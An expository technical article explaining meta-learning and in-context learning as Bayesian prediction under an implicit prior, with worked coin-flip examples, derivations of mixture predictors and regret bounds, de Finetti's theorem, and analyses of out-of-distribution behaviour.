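# Meta-learning and in-context learning as selection of an implicit prior

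## What it means to learn a prior from many tasks

Meta-learning, or learning to learn, is a family of machine-learning methods that train a system on many related tasks so that it can learn a new one from a few examples. A task here is one source of data, such as a coin with a fixed bias or a single regression function, that generates a sequence of examples. Ordinary training uses one source throughout, while meta-learning keeps changing the source. The only thing worth keeping from one task to the next is therefore what the sources have in common.

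Two learning processes run at different speeds. The outer loop is ordinary training, in which an algorithm such as gradient descent makes small changes to the model's weights over many tasks. The inner learner is the procedure that the trained model carries out on a single new task while its weights stay fixed. What the model learns about that task is held in its activations, the numbers that pass through the network as it processes an input, and is lost once the input ends. When the examples are part of the input, as in a language model's prompt, this faster process is called in-context learning.

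A learner estimating a coin's bias from four flips needs a prior, which is a starting assumption about what biases coins tend to have. In theory, a model with enough capacity and training will make the same predictions as a Bayesian reasoner whose prior is the task distribution, the probability distribution from which the training tasks were drawn. If real networks did this exactly, choosing the training tasks would also choose the prior. The theory is partly true of real networks, and most of the research tries to determine which parts hold.

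### From recurrent networks to GPT-3

A recurrent network can learn while its weights stay fixed. *Meta-Learning with Backpropagation* (Younger, Hochreiter and Conwell, 2001), building on work from 1990, explained how. The network feeds its activity back into itself, so these signals can hold information about the function it is currently learning, while the weights encode the rule for updating them. On this view, a recurrent network with random weights already implements a very inefficient learning algorithm, and gradient descent on the weights improves that algorithm.

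The same three researchers reported the main experiments in a companion paper, Hochreiter, Younger and Conwell (2001), *Learning To Learn Using Gradient Descent*. At each step the network received the argument of an unknown function and the correct answer to the previous step. (It needed past answers to learn from, but could have copied the current one.) The function changed after a set number of examples. Of the designs they tried, only the long short-term memory network, or LSTM, a recurrent network with gated memory cells, succeeded. An LSTM with 5,373 weights became able to learn new quadratic functions of two variables from about 35 examples each. According to Younger and colleagues, ordinary learning and meta-learning differ only in their training data, which consists of many examples of one function in ordinary learning and examples of many functions in meta-learning. Hochreiter and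 colleagues already offered a "Bayes view", in which meta-learning shifts the prior of the inner learner.

Two groups extended the method to reinforcement learning, where a system chooses actions and receives rewards instead of correct answers. Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to reinforcement learn*, and Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016), in *RL²*, both fed a recurrent network its own last action and the reward that followed. Wang and colleagues call the distribution over training environments "the prior", and Duan and colleagues say it reflects the prior they want to distil into the agent. The learned procedure need not resemble the algorithm that produced it. For instance, it can have a different effective learning rate and explore in a different way.

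Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) presented GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. They put a description of a task and typically 10 to 100 demonstrations into the prompt, then let the model continue the text without changing its weights. Its accuracy on the trivia benchmark TriviaQA was 64.3% with no demonstrations, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with many. They described learning from the prompt as the inner loop of meta-learning and training on ordinary text prediction as the outer loop. They left open whether the model learns a new task from scratch or recognises one from its training.

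Unlike its predecessors, GPT-3 learned from a task distribution that nobody had designed. The tasks were implicit in the text, wherever a passage happened to repeat some pattern, so nobody could write down the training prior. *Learning to Learn a Language* (2026) takes the opposite approach, training a transformer (the architecture behind GPT-3) only on artificial sequences from a designed prior that contains no language. Real text then appears only in the model's context.

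### Four coin flips under two priors

Asked what number comes after 1, 2, 3, 4, most people answer 5. But the polynomial t⁴ − 10t³ + 35t² − 49t + 24 also passes through all four numbers, and its next value is 29. Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019) use this example in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* to show that data alone never determine a prediction. A learner also needs an inductive bias, which is whatever makes it prefer one generalisation over another that fits the same data. This bias can greatly reduce the number of examples a learner needs. Bencomo, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias*, cite an earlier experiment in which a network with meta-learned starting weights learned new linguistic rules from 100 examples, while the same architecture with random starting weights needed roughly 20,000.

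In Bayesian statistics the prior expresses this bias in numbers. A prior gives each possible task θ a probability before any data. Bayes' rule then multiplies that probability by the likelihood, which is how probable θ makes the data, and rescales so that everything sums to one. The result is the posterior. To forecast the next observation, the Bayesian reasoner averages the forecasts of all the tasks, each with its posterior probability as its weight:

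P(next | data) = Σ P(θ | data) × P(next | θ, data), summed over all θ.

This average is the posterior predictive distribution.

Suppose a coin has come up heads three times in four flips, and first assume that every probability of heads θ between 0 and 1 was equally likely beforehand. The posterior is then proportional to θ³(1 − θ). Its mean, (heads + 1) / (flips + 2), is the probability that the next flip is heads, which here is 4/6, or about 0.667.

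Suppose instead that only two kinds of coin exist, equally common, with biases 0.2 and 0.8. The first produces a particular sequence of three heads and one tail with probability 0.2³ × 0.8 = 0.0064, and the second with probability 0.8³ × 0.2 = 0.1024. The second is sixteen times as likely to have produced the data, so its posterior probability is 16/17, about 0.941. The forecast is 0.941 × 0.8 + 0.059 × 0.2, or 0.765.

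The flips are the same in both cases and so is the rule of inference. Only the prior differs, and it goes on making a difference as data accumulate:

| Data so far | Forecast of heads, uniform prior | Forecast of heads, biases 0.2 or 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| No flips | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 head in 1 flip | 0.667 | 0.680 |
| 3 heads in 4 flips | 0.667 | 0.765 |
| 6 heads in 8 flips | 0.700 | 0.798 |
| 60 heads in 100 flips | 0.598 | 0.800 |

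The two learners make the same prediction for the first flip, but after a hundred flips their predictions differ widely. This is because the two-coin prior assigns zero probability to a bias of 0.6, and no amount of evidence can raise that probability.

The prior also determines what a learner has to remember. Under the uniform prior, the forecast depends on both the number of heads and the number of tails. Under the two-coin prior, it depends only on the difference between them, because each head multiplies the odds on the 0.8 coin by four and each tail divides them by four. A summary that keeps everything relevant to future predictions is a sufficient statistic, and a meta-learner has to find one on its own. Ortega and colleagues trained a network of 20 LSTM cells on ten-flip sequences from coins of unknown bias, then plotted its memory states. The states formed a grid much like the one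 theory predicts for pairs of head and tail counts.

### What a selection theorem claims

Training scores the inner learner's predictions and adjusts the weights accordingly, without inspecting how the learner produces them. Whatever inner procedure earns good scores remains. *Selection Theorems* (Wentworth, 2021) introduced the term "selection theorem" for a mathematical result about which kinds of inner agent an outer optimisation process favours across some broad class of environments. The outer process can be machine-learning training, natural selection or economic competition.

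A selection theorem typically assumes part of an agent's make-up and derives another part. Wentworth's standard example is the coherence theorems of decision theory. They assume an agent that interacts with the world only through bets, and derive that any undominated strategy is equivalent to maximising expected utility under some probability distribution. A selection theorem can describe an optimum without mentioning selection, in which case one needs a separate reason to believe that the outer process gets anywhere near that optimum.

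The claim about Bayesian prediction assumes that a model outputs probabilities for the next observation and that training scores them by log loss (minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to what happened). Under these assumptions, the best possible predictor behaves like a Bayesian reasoner whose prior is the task distribution. The claim leaves open how the network does this internally and whether training produces such a predictor.

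The objective amounts to predicting well. It is the same for every coin-flip model and contains no information about coins. The choice of tasks, meaning which biases appear in training and how often, determines what the ideal inner learner predicts before it sees any data and how quickly its predictions change afterwards.

Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, proves selection theorems for agents that act, and there the dependence on tasks is explicit. In the simplest case the agent must bet on how often an action, tried n times in some state, will lead to a particular next state: at most k times, or more than k. Suppose that across all such bets the agent falls short of the best possible success rate by a fraction of at most δ on average. Then one can compute from its choices alone an estimate of the environment's transition probabilities, with an average error of at most

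t/√n + δ/c + a term of order 1/n,

where t and c are constants that depend on how lopsided a bet has to be to count as clear-cut. So competence at bets over many attempts forces something like a world model. Competence at one-step bets (n = 1) does not. Nayebi adds that no theorem of this kind can force an agent to distinguish states that its goals never test.

The last row of the coin table is a mild case of that limit. If a model is trained only on coins with biases 0.2 and 0.8, its training data will almost never include a sequence with 60 heads in 100 flips. The ideal predictor's answer for such a sequence is 0.800, but errors on these sequences add almost nothing to the training loss, so a real network may well answer differently.

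### Three things that pass for the prior

A network's "prior" can mean the task distribution used in training, the prior implied by the trained model's behaviour, or the bias of the architecture and optimiser towards some predictors over others. Much confusion comes from switching between these meanings.

The task distribution, or training prior, is a property of the data. In a coin experiment, a line of code specifies it. In *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, McCoy and Griffiths (2023) write down a Bayesian model that has the bias they want, sample many tasks from its prior (each task is a language), and have a neural network meta-learn from the samples. They argue that controlling the Bayesian model controls the bias the network acquires.

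The implicit prior is the prior under which the trained model's actual predictions would be Bayesian, so we can test whether the network acquired the training prior by examining its predictions. Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026), in *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, trained a transformer on flips of coins with uniformly distributed biases, let it generate long sequences from an empty prompt, and recorded the share of heads in each. The shares closely followed the uniform prior. After a prompt with 5 heads in 32 flips, they followed the correct posterior too. The implicit prior matches the training prior in this small example, but the two can differ. Transformers trained on a large but finite set of tasks can behave as if their prior covered the whole family the tasks came from, even though a prior limited to the set would give a lower training loss.

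One forecast is not enough to identify an implicit prior, as the first row of the coin table shows. A model may also have no implicit prior. For example, if it forecasts 0.7 after heads-tails and 0.4 after tails-heads, no prior over coin biases could produce both numbers, because under any such prior the forecast doesn't depend on the order of the flips.

The preference of the architecture and optimiser is different again, because it exists before the first task arrives. Ortega and colleagues list the model's inductive biases, the smoothness of the loss landscape, the optimiser and the memory capacity among the factors that determine how close training comes to the ideal. They also note that runs from different random starts can end with different memory structures. This preference differs from the biases of the finished inner learner, some of which the outer algorithm may lack, as *From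 Frege to chatGPT* (2024) points out.

An early result hints at its influence. Hochreiter and colleagues trained LSTMs on one family of smooth functions with 64 examples per function and again with 1,000. The short sequences gave an inner learner that settled after about 10 examples, the long ones a more exact learner that took about 50. An exact Bayesian predictor would face no such trade-off, because its forecast is already the best available at every position. (The two runs also differed in how many passes they made over the data, so the comparison is a rough one.)

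Bencomo and colleagues measured the influence of architecture more directly, with 430 meta-trained models of four common types. Their inner learner takes one gradient step from learned starting weights, so the results apply to in-context learning only by analogy. In one task, the networks had to infer a hidden rule about objects with four binary features. With five labelled examples and 200 steps of conventional training from random weights, they reached accuracies from 0.635 to 0.734, depending on the architecture and input format. After meta-learning, the range was 0.823 to 0.858, which reduced the gap between best and worst to about a third of its original size.

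Meta-training worked less well on modular arithmetic, where the network must infer an unknown modulus from noisy samples. With 20 examples in image form, the mean squared error on the odd moduli used in training was 0.123 for the LSTM and 0.884 for the transformer. On even moduli, which were new to both networks, the errors rose to 0.873 and 2.476. Meta-training had not removed the difference between architectures even on familiar moduli, and neither architecture generalized well to new ones.

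## Why minimising prediction loss over tasks gives a Bayesian predictor

The derivation by Ortega and colleagues starts from a simple training loop. Each round resets the network's memory to a fixed starting state, draws a task θ with probability P(θ), and then draws a sequence x from that task. At every position, the network assigns probabilities to the next observation and incurs the log loss on the observation that follows. Gradient descent then adjusts the weights to lower the total loss. The task appears in neither the network's input nor the loss, so the network must predict from the observations alone. Without the reset, the network would start each new task with observations from the previous one in its memory.

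### The best predictor is a mixture

Write q(x) for the probability that the network assigns to a whole sequence, which is the product of its forecasts at each position. Its total log loss on the sequence is −log q(x), so its expected loss is

L(q) = Σθ P(θ) Σx P(x | θ) × [−log q(x)].

Because q(x) does not depend on θ, we can do the sum over tasks first. That leaves −Σx P(x) log q(x), where

P(x) = Σθ P(θ) P(x | θ)

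is the mixture distribution: the probability of x for someone who knows how often each task occurs but not which one produced this sequence. Adding and subtracting log P(x) then splits the loss in two:

L(q) = −Σx P(x) log P(x) + Σx P(x) log [P(x) / q(x)].

The first term is the entropy of the mixture, which depends only on the data. The second is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of q from P, which measures how badly q approximates P. It can't be negative, because ln z ≤ z − 1 for every positive z, with equality only at z = 1. If z = q(x)/P(x), the average of ln z over sequences drawn from P is minus the divergence, and the inequality shows that this average is at most Σ q(x) − Σ P(x), which is at most zero. So the loss is lowest exactly when q(x) = P(x) for every sequence that training can produce.

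If the prior contains two equally common coins, with biases 0.2 and 0.8, the mixture gives the two-flip sequences heads-heads and tails-tails a probability of 0.34 each, and the other two sequences 0.16 each. Its expected loss is 1.904 bits. Knowing which coin was in use would lower this by 0.460 bits, to 1.444 bits. A network that always predicts 0.5 gives each of the four sequences a probability of 0.25, so its expected loss is 2 bits. The extra 0.096 bits is its divergence from the mixture, the only part of the loss that training can remove.

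### How Bayes' rule gets in

A mixture sounds like a fixed average of the tasks, but its forecasts adapt. To find the forecast after some history h, divide the probability of h followed by the next observation by the probability of h alone:

P(next | h) = Σθ P(θ) P(h | θ) P(next | θ, h) / P(h) = Σθ P(θ | h) P(next | θ, h).

The second step uses Bayes' rule, since P(θ) P(h | θ) / P(h) is the posterior probability of θ. The result is the posterior predictive distribution. In the two-coin example, the predicted probability of heads after one head is 0.34/0.5 = 0.68, as before, although the training loop never computes a posterior.

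The argument also applies to each position separately. Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025) point out in *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* that the expected loss at each position has its own minimum, which a predictor reaches only by forecasting the true conditional probabilities there. The ideal predictor therefore never has to sacrifice early forecasts for late ones. With the two coins, the minimum is 1 bit for the first flip and 0.904 bits for the second, and it approaches 0.722 bits as flips accumulate. Riechers and colleagues identify in-context learning with this fall in loss. For a model trained on a single coin, the minimum is the same at every position and there is nothing to learn in context, because past flips carry no information about future ones.

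Ortega and colleagues also explain the result by noting that the training samples are already "Bayes-filtered". In a million training sequences, half from each of the two coins, about 3,200 from the 0.2 coin and 51,200 from the 0.8 coin will begin heads, heads, tails, heads. The ratio of these counts, 1 to 16, equals the posterior odds. The next flip is heads in about 41,600 of these 54,400 sequences, or 76.5%, which matches the Bayesian forecast of 0.765. Because sampling already weights the coins by their posterior probabilities, the network only has to fit the frequency with which heads follows that history in its training data.

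Training on sampled tasks is useful because sampling is often much easier than inference. In *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions*, Genewein, Delétang and colleagues (2023) trained networks on flips of coins whose bias changes at unobserved moments. There are 2²⁵⁵ ways to cut 256 flips into segments, and efficient exact Bayesian predictors exist only for certain distributions of the switching points, but generating such sequences takes a few lines of code. Training then does the computation for inference in advance, which researchers call amortised inference. This can require a lot of computation. Ortega and colleagues warn that the sampled average converges slowly and that current networks need a great deal of data.

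Meta-learning can happen without anyone designing the tasks. Ortega and colleagues consider a learner with finitely many memory states that reads one endless stream from a single deterministic source. At least one memory state must recur infinitely often. If the stream is divided at each recurrence, every piece begins with the learner in the same memory state, as if it had been reset. The source's hidden state may differ between pieces, so it serves as the task. Training on a long enough stretch of the stream therefore amounts to meta-learning, though they note that it is hard to control what the system meta-learns this way.

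### What a rare task costs

Suppose the true task is θ*. Every term in the mixture is non-negative, so P(x) is at least P(θ*) P(x | θ*). Taking minus the logarithm of both sides gives

−log P(x) ≤ −log P(x | θ*) + log [1 / P(θ*)].

The left side is the total loss of the Bayesian predictor, and the first term on the right is the loss of a predictor that knows the task. The difference between these losses, the regret, is therefore at most log [1 / P(θ*)]. If the task has a prior probability of 1/1000, the regret is at most about 10 bits on any sequence of any length. Over 1,000 observations, that averages less than 0.01 bits each. *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* (Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2026) shows that the expected divergences between the true task's forecasts and the mixture's, summed over all steps, stay below the same bound, so the forecasts converge.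 The posterior need not settle on the true task, because data cannot change the odds between two tasks that always give the same forecasts.

The bound suggests that the exact proportions of training tasks matter fairly little. Halving a task's frequency adds one bit to the bound. With a million equally common tasks, the ideal predictor's loss is at most 20 bits higher than it would be if the task were specified in advance. The bound is infinite only for a task with a prior probability of zero.

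But the bound applies to the exact mixture, which a trained network only approximates, and training barely penalises errors on rare tasks. If a network's loss is 100 bits higher than the mixture's on a task with prior probability 1/1000, and equal to it on every other task, its average training loss is only 0.1 bits higher. So a network can have a low average loss and still predict very poorly on a rare task, even though the exact mixture would lose at most about 10 bits more on that task than a predictor that knew the task in advance.

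The uniform prior over coin biases needs a separate calculation because it gives any single bias a probability of zero. Under this prior, a particular sequence of n flips with k heads has probability 1/[(n + 1) × C(n, k)], where C(n, k) is the number of sequences with that many heads. No coin can give the sequence a probability above 1/C(n, k). The regret is therefore at most log₂(n + 1) bits, or 6.7 bits after 100 flips. It can keep growing, but so slowly that the regret per flip goes to zero.

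### Squared loss, and how close training gets

This derivation relies heavily on log loss. If the network outputs a single number and training penalises its squared error, the best output is the posterior mean, and no other feature of the posterior affects it. Suppose two functions remain equally likely after a few examples, and their values at the next input are −1 and +1. The best output is 0, which neither function would give, and which is also the best output for a learner certain that the value is 0. For coin flips coded as 0 and 1, the mean is the probability of a 1, so it determines the whole predictive distribution. In regression, however, quite different priors can lead to the same outputs.

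Wakayama and Suzuki (2025), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, split the expected squared error into two parts. The posterior variance is the error that even the ideal predictor makes, because the examples so far leave the function uncertain. The Bayes gap is the distance between the trained model and the ideal one. For a simplified transformer that gives every example equal weight, they bound the gap, up to constants and logarithmic factors, by

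m^(−2α/d) + m/(pN) + 1/N.

Here N is the number of training sequences, each with its own freshly drawn function, p is the number of examples per sequence, and m is the number of features the network can learn. The exponent depends on the smoothness α of the ideal predictor and the dimension d of an example. More features make the first term smaller and the second larger. Longer sequences reduce only the second term, so in this bound more examples per task can't make up for having too few tasks.

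The theorem assumes that training finds the weights with the lowest loss on the training data, which gradient descent may not do. According to Genewein and colleagues (2023), a meta-trained network is Bayes-optimal only if some setting of its weights produces the Bayesian predictor and training reaches that setting. *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* (2023), which proposes using such networks as models of human learning, mentions no theorem that guarantees training will reach it. The result also depends on the amount of data, because the loss on a finite sample of sequences only approximates the expected loss.

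The result still holds approximately when these conditions are not fully met. Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, argue that models will get closer to the Bayesian ideal as they improve. On the training distribution, this follows from the split of the loss above. The entropy is constant, so any reduction in expected loss is an equal reduction in divergence from the mixture.

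This guarantee does not extend beyond that distribution. The divergence weights each sequence by P(x), so the training objective determines the predictor only on the support, the sequences with positive probability. *A Research Question*, an undated note on the subject, calls the predictor's behaviour outside the support non-identifiable. In practice, some sequences inside the support are also too rare for training to determine the forecast, such as the earlier example of 60 heads in 100 flips, which the two coins can produce but seldom do.

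### What the memory has to hold

A network with fixed weights can give different forecasts after two histories only if the histories leave it in different internal states. The Bayesian predictor's forecasts depend on the history, so a network needs some memory to match them. Genewein and colleagues proved in 2023 that a predictor without memory, however large, cannot approach the Bayesian mixture's forecasts on every task if two of the tasks keep requiring different forecasts.

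A predictor needs to store more than its current forecast. Under the uniform prior, the forecast for heads is 0.5 both after one head and one tail and after five of each. If the next flip is heads, the first forecast should rise to 0.6 and the second only to 0.538. A recurrent network that had merged the two histories would get at least one of these wrong. Riechers and colleagues therefore put two histories in the same "predictive state" if every possible continuation has the same probability after either one. These states are the smallest sufficient statistic for prediction at every later step.

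The number of predictive states depends on the prior. There are 2,047 histories of up to ten flips, including the empty one. Under the uniform prior they fall into 66 predictive states, one for each pair of head and tail counts. Under the two-coin prior there are 21, because only the difference between the counts matters. Ortega and colleagues note that if the tasks have no such regularities, the number of cases a network must learn grows exponentially with sequence length. The choice of tasks therefore affects both what the ideal predictor predicts and how hard it is to learn.

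The argument implies that a network must distinguish histories that require different predictions, but not that it must merge the others, so a trained network may keep distinctions it never needs. The argument also applies more strongly to recurrent networks than to transformers, because a recurrent network must carry everything it will need in its current state. A transformer can look back at the earlier flips at each step, so it could in principle recount them every time.

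### When a predictor has a prior

So far the prior has been known and the predictor has followed from it. De Finetti's theorem, a classical result in probability theory, goes in the other direction. Take any predictor, however it came about, and multiply its forecasts together to get a probability for every sequence. Suppose that these probabilities are exchangeable, so that reordering a sequence never changes its probability, and that this holds for sequences of unlimited length. Then there is exactly one distribution Π such that

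q(x₁, …, xₙ) = ∫ p(x₁ | θ) × … × p(xₙ | θ) dΠ(θ) for every n.

The predictor behaves exactly as if its observations were independent draws from a single source θ, itself drawn from Π. Π is therefore its implicit prior. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) identifies Π with the prior over tasks in in-context learning. For coins, Π is the distribution of the share of heads in very long sequences generated by the predictor, so Aswadi and colleagues could look for a transformer's prior in its own samples.

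*Deep de Finetti* (2023), which applies the theorem to language models, stresses that exchangeable observations may be correlated. In the two-coin example, the probability of heads rises from 0.5 on the first flip to 0.68 after one head, because the first flip is evidence about the coin. In-context learning uses this kind of correlation.

*Elicitation without Backpropagation* (2026) notes that a transformer's forecasts always define a distribution over sequences, but have a de Finetti prior only if that distribution is exchangeable. Standard transformers do not enforce exchangeability, and *Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning* (2025) describes methods for bringing in-context learning closer to it.

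The requirement of unlimited length is necessary. If two cards, one marked heads and one marked tails, are shuffled and turned over one at a time, heads-tails and tails-heads are equally likely, so the sequence is exchangeable, but heads-heads is impossible. No prior over coins can reproduce this, because any prior that gives the first flip even odds gives heads-heads a probability of at least 0.25.

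The prior is unique only if tasks are limited to sources with independent observations. Without that restriction, every predictor has a trivial Bayesian description in which the prior puts all its weight on a single "task", the predictor's own distribution over sequences. This matters for language, which is not exchangeable because word order carries meaning. Attributing a prior to a language model requires first deciding what counts as a task, and Genewein and colleagues acknowledge in their 2026 review that a definition for internet text "remains elusive".

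### The "as if" objection

The derivation concerns only the network's forecasts, so a meta-trained network may only behave as if it were Bayesian. Székely and Orbán (2024), in *Bayes beyond the predictive distribution*, raise a version of this objection to *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition*. First, they argue that the posterior predictive distribution depends on the prior most when data are scarce, which is when it is unclear which prior a meta-learned model assumes. With plentiful data, equivalence to a Bayesian model is easier to establish, but the prior usually matters less. Second, they argue that a researcher who builds a Bayesian model states the prior and the assumptions about how the data arise, and can therefore vary them and test the alternatives. In a meta-learned network, these assumptions may stay hidden.

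The first point is weak when the experimenter wrote the task distribution, because the theory then predicts the forecast after zero, one or two observations as definitely as after a thousand, and we can check each prediction. The point is much stronger for a model trained on internet text, because nobody can write down its task distribution.

The usual reply to the second point is that a recurrent network that makes the right forecasts throughout must carry a sufficient statistic in its memory. For coins, the head and tail counts, together with the prior, determine the whole posterior. There is evidence for such structure inside trained networks. *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) reports that meta-trained and Bayes-optimal agents can approximately simulate each other's computations. *Transformers represent belief state geometry in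 their residual stream* (2024) reports that a linear projection of a transformer's activations recovers the predicted Bayesian beliefs.

Finding counts of heads and tails in a network's memory is a good reply to the charge that nothing inside the network corresponds to Bayesian updating. It is a weaker reply about the prior, because learners with different priors can store the same counts. After three heads and one tail, a learner with a uniform prior gives the next toss a 0.667 probability of heads. A learner with the Jeffreys prior, which favours strongly biased coins, gives it (3 + ½)/(4 + 1) = 0.7. The prior affects how a learner turns the counts into a forecast, so the counts alone don't reveal it.

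The Bayesian interpretation is even weaker when the inner learner works by changing its weights, as McCoy and Griffiths's LSTM does. The outer loop finds good starting weights, and ordinary gradient descent then trains the network on each new language. In *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors"* (2026), Well, Tarshish and colleagues object that this only changes the starting weights and adds no prior to the objective. When they trained the network for 55 passes over the data instead of the original 6 to 15, it overfitted on all 56 test languages, most clearly where few test strings had occurred in training. An exact Bayesian learner would not get worse with more computation on the same data.

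They also tested the language in which some number n of a's is followed by the same number of b's. After 1,000 training strings with n no higher than 16, the network predicted the end of the string correctly up to n = 38 but failed for larger n. The Bayesian model it was meant to imitate had found the exact rule. One could still regard early stopping as a prior that favours weights near the starting point. Well and colleagues reply that the known proof of this covers only a special case of linear regression, and that the method does not determine the right time to stop. A network that learns in context does not need a stopping time, because it makes one forecast per observation and training has scored all of them.

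## What theory predicts when a task lies outside the training distribution

The Bayesian guarantee covers tasks drawn from the training prior. A task outside that prior may still produce data that the training tasks could have produced. For example, a predictor trained on coins with biases of 0.2 and 0.8 may be tested on a coin with bias 0.6. Every sequence of flips has positive probability under the training prior, so Bayes' rule gives a definite forecast and we can calculate how bad it will be. If no training task could have produced the input, training does not determine the forecast.

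### The posterior settles on the nearest task

The 0.6 coin gives about 20 more heads than tails in every hundred flips. Each surplus head multiplies the odds on the 0.8 coin by four, so after a hundred flips those odds are typically around 4²⁰, or a trillion to one. The predictor then puts almost all its probability on the 0.8 coin and forecasts a 0.8 chance of heads from then on, though the true chance is 0.6.

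The Kullback-Leibler divergence gives the price. If the true bias is p and the forecast is q, the expected extra loss on a flip is

p log₂(p/q) + (1 − p) log₂[(1 − p)/(1 − q)].

For p = 0.6, the KL divergence from p to q is 0.151 bits at q = 0.8 and 0.551 bits at q = 0.2. The 0.8 coin is therefore nearer, and the predictor keeps losing about 0.15 bits per flip indefinitely, or about 150 bits over 1,000 flips. A learner with a uniform prior converges to 0.6, and its regret over the same flips is at most 10 bits.

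More data can even make the forecasts worse. On the first flip the two-coin predictor forecasts 0.5, and its excess loss is only 0.029 bits. Müller, Hollmann and Hutter (2024), in *Bayes' Power for Explaining In-Context Learning Generalizations*, give a similar example with a fair coin and a prior split between biases of 0.3 and 0.6. The average forecast is close to 0.5 after a few flips, then drifts to 0.6. They describe such predictors as becoming exponentially worse, but it is the odds favoring one wrong coin over the other that grow exponentially. The excess loss per flip levels off, in their example at 0.029 bits.

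*Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) proves a general version for independent observations. The posterior concentrates around the task in the prior's support with the smallest divergence from the true source, if that divergence is finite, the prior puts enough mass near that task, and the set of tasks is not too complex. *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models* (Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin, 2013) shows by example that the usual assumption about the prior's support is not enough by itself. If two tasks are equally near the true source, the posterior may not settle on either. For example, a fair coin is 0.322 bits from both a coin with a 0.2 probability of heads and one with a 0.8 probability. The log odds between those two coins therefore follow a random walk, and the predictor swings between near-certainty in one and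 near-certainty in the other.

The nearest task may still match the true task in the respect that matters. Among other examples, Kleijn and van der Vaart consider regression with a prior that wrongly assumes normally distributed noise. Under their conditions, the posterior still converges to the correct regression function, and only the noise model stays wrong.

### An average can fit a task that no training task resembles

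Before the posterior concentrates on one task, the model's prediction is an average over several tasks and can have a shape that none of them has. Müller and colleagues trained small transformers on families of simple functions and compared their predictions with the exact posterior. A transformer trained only on step functions predicted smooth curves, because it averaged over steps at the many positions that fitted the examples. Another was trained only on sine waves of a single frequency. Given points from a wave of a different frequency, it predicted a nearly flat line, because the points did not determine the wave's phase and the candidate waves cancelled out.

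Müller and colleagues also trained a transformer on a mixture of sine waves and sloping straight lines. Given points from a slightly sloping sine wave, which belongs to neither family, it predicted a sloping wave. They say earlier researchers had thought this impossible. The exact posterior makes much the same prediction, so Bayesian averaging over the training tasks is enough to explain the result.

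But even when a suitable average exists, Bayes' rule may not produce it. For example, equal weights on two single-step functions would perfectly reproduce a function that steps up and later steps down again. Each single-step function predicts part of the data very badly, however, so both get little posterior weight. The actual forecast is much too flat, and extra data do not help. The two-coin predictor has the same problem. It would forecast 0.6 if it gave the 0.8 coin a probability of two thirds, but Bayes' rule scores each coin separately and never scores their average.

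### How the training distribution sets the cost of a mismatch

Most mismatches are less extreme than the 0.6 coin, because the prior gives the new task some probability, only not much. Azizian and Hasan (2025), in *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?*, bound the error of an exact Bayesian predictor after T observations from a task θ*. They measure the average divergence per observation between the true task and the tasks that the posterior favours. Up to a constant factor, it is at most

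log[1/π(θ*)] / T + a term of order (log T)/T,

where π is the density of the training prior. The second term does not depend on the prior in any important way, so the first one determines how much slower an unusual task is to learn.

The bound therefore depends heavily on the tails of the prior. For a one-dimensional task ten standard deviations from the centre, log(1/π) is about 51 under a normal prior. It is about 10 under a Student-t prior with the same variance and three degrees of freedom, because that density falls off much more slowly. If the prior density at θ* is zero, the bound also includes the divergence per observation between θ* and a substitute task that the prior covers. This term does not shrink with more data, and it corresponds to the 0.15 bits per flip.

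Training on as broad a prior as possible is not always best in practice. Azizian and Hasan prove a second bound, on how far a trained model's error on new tasks exceeds its training error, and it gets worse as the prior's tails get heavier. In their linear regression experiments with unlimited training tasks, transformers trained on heavy-tailed priors did better than those trained on light-tailed priors under large shifts but worse under small ones. With few training tasks, the heavy-tailed priors lost their advantage.

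In several dimensions the direction of the mismatch matters as well as its size. Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2025), in *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning*, derived an exact error formula for a simplified transformer with linear attention. Each task is a vector of d regression coefficients. The training vectors have covariance matrix C_train and the test vectors C_test. In the limit of high dimension, the test error is

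e_scalar + tr(C_test K)/d.

The first part depends on C_test only through its overall scale. The matrix K depends on C_train, the number of distinct training tasks, the context length and the noise. It has the same eigenvectors as C_train, with the eigenvalues in reverse order (proved for large enough training sets), so test tasks produce less error along directions that varied more in training.

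This formula implies, surprisingly, that adding distinct training tasks can raise the error on badly aligned test tasks. It also implies that when there are few distinct training tasks, it can be better to train on a distribution that concentrates more of its variation in the main directions than the test distribution does. Neither result contradicts the Bayesian theorem, because training on a different distribution can help only a model that falls short of the ideal predictor.

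Letey and colleagues also tested their alignment measure on a two-layer transformer with ordinary attention, where its rank correlation with the test error was 0.99. A much cruder measure, the trace of C_test C_train⁻¹, reached 0.96, so most of the predictive power comes from knowing which directions training covered.

Longer contexts help with only some mismatches. *Optimal Attention Temperature Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning under Distribution Shift* (2025) analyses a related regression model, in which the influence of the task distribution fades as the context grows. Longer contexts do not correct for a change in the input covariance, because the weights encode the training covariance and a mismatch moves the model away from the Bayesian optimum.

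### Guarantees within a neighbourhood of the prior

These results mostly describe ideal or simplified predictors. A trained network adds an error of its own, and a shift can magnify it. Ma, Wang and Samworth (2025), in *Optimal In-context Adaptivity and Distributional Robustness of Transformers*, bound the combined effect for regression functions with values between −R and R. The expected squared distance between the network's prediction and the true function is at most

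4R √[(χ² + 1) × E] + 2B.

B is the error of the exact Bayesian predictor on the test tasks, and E is the network's excess error over that predictor on the training distribution. The chi-squared divergence χ² measures the shift between the training and test distributions. χ² + 1 is the ratio of a task's test probability to its training probability, averaged over test tasks.

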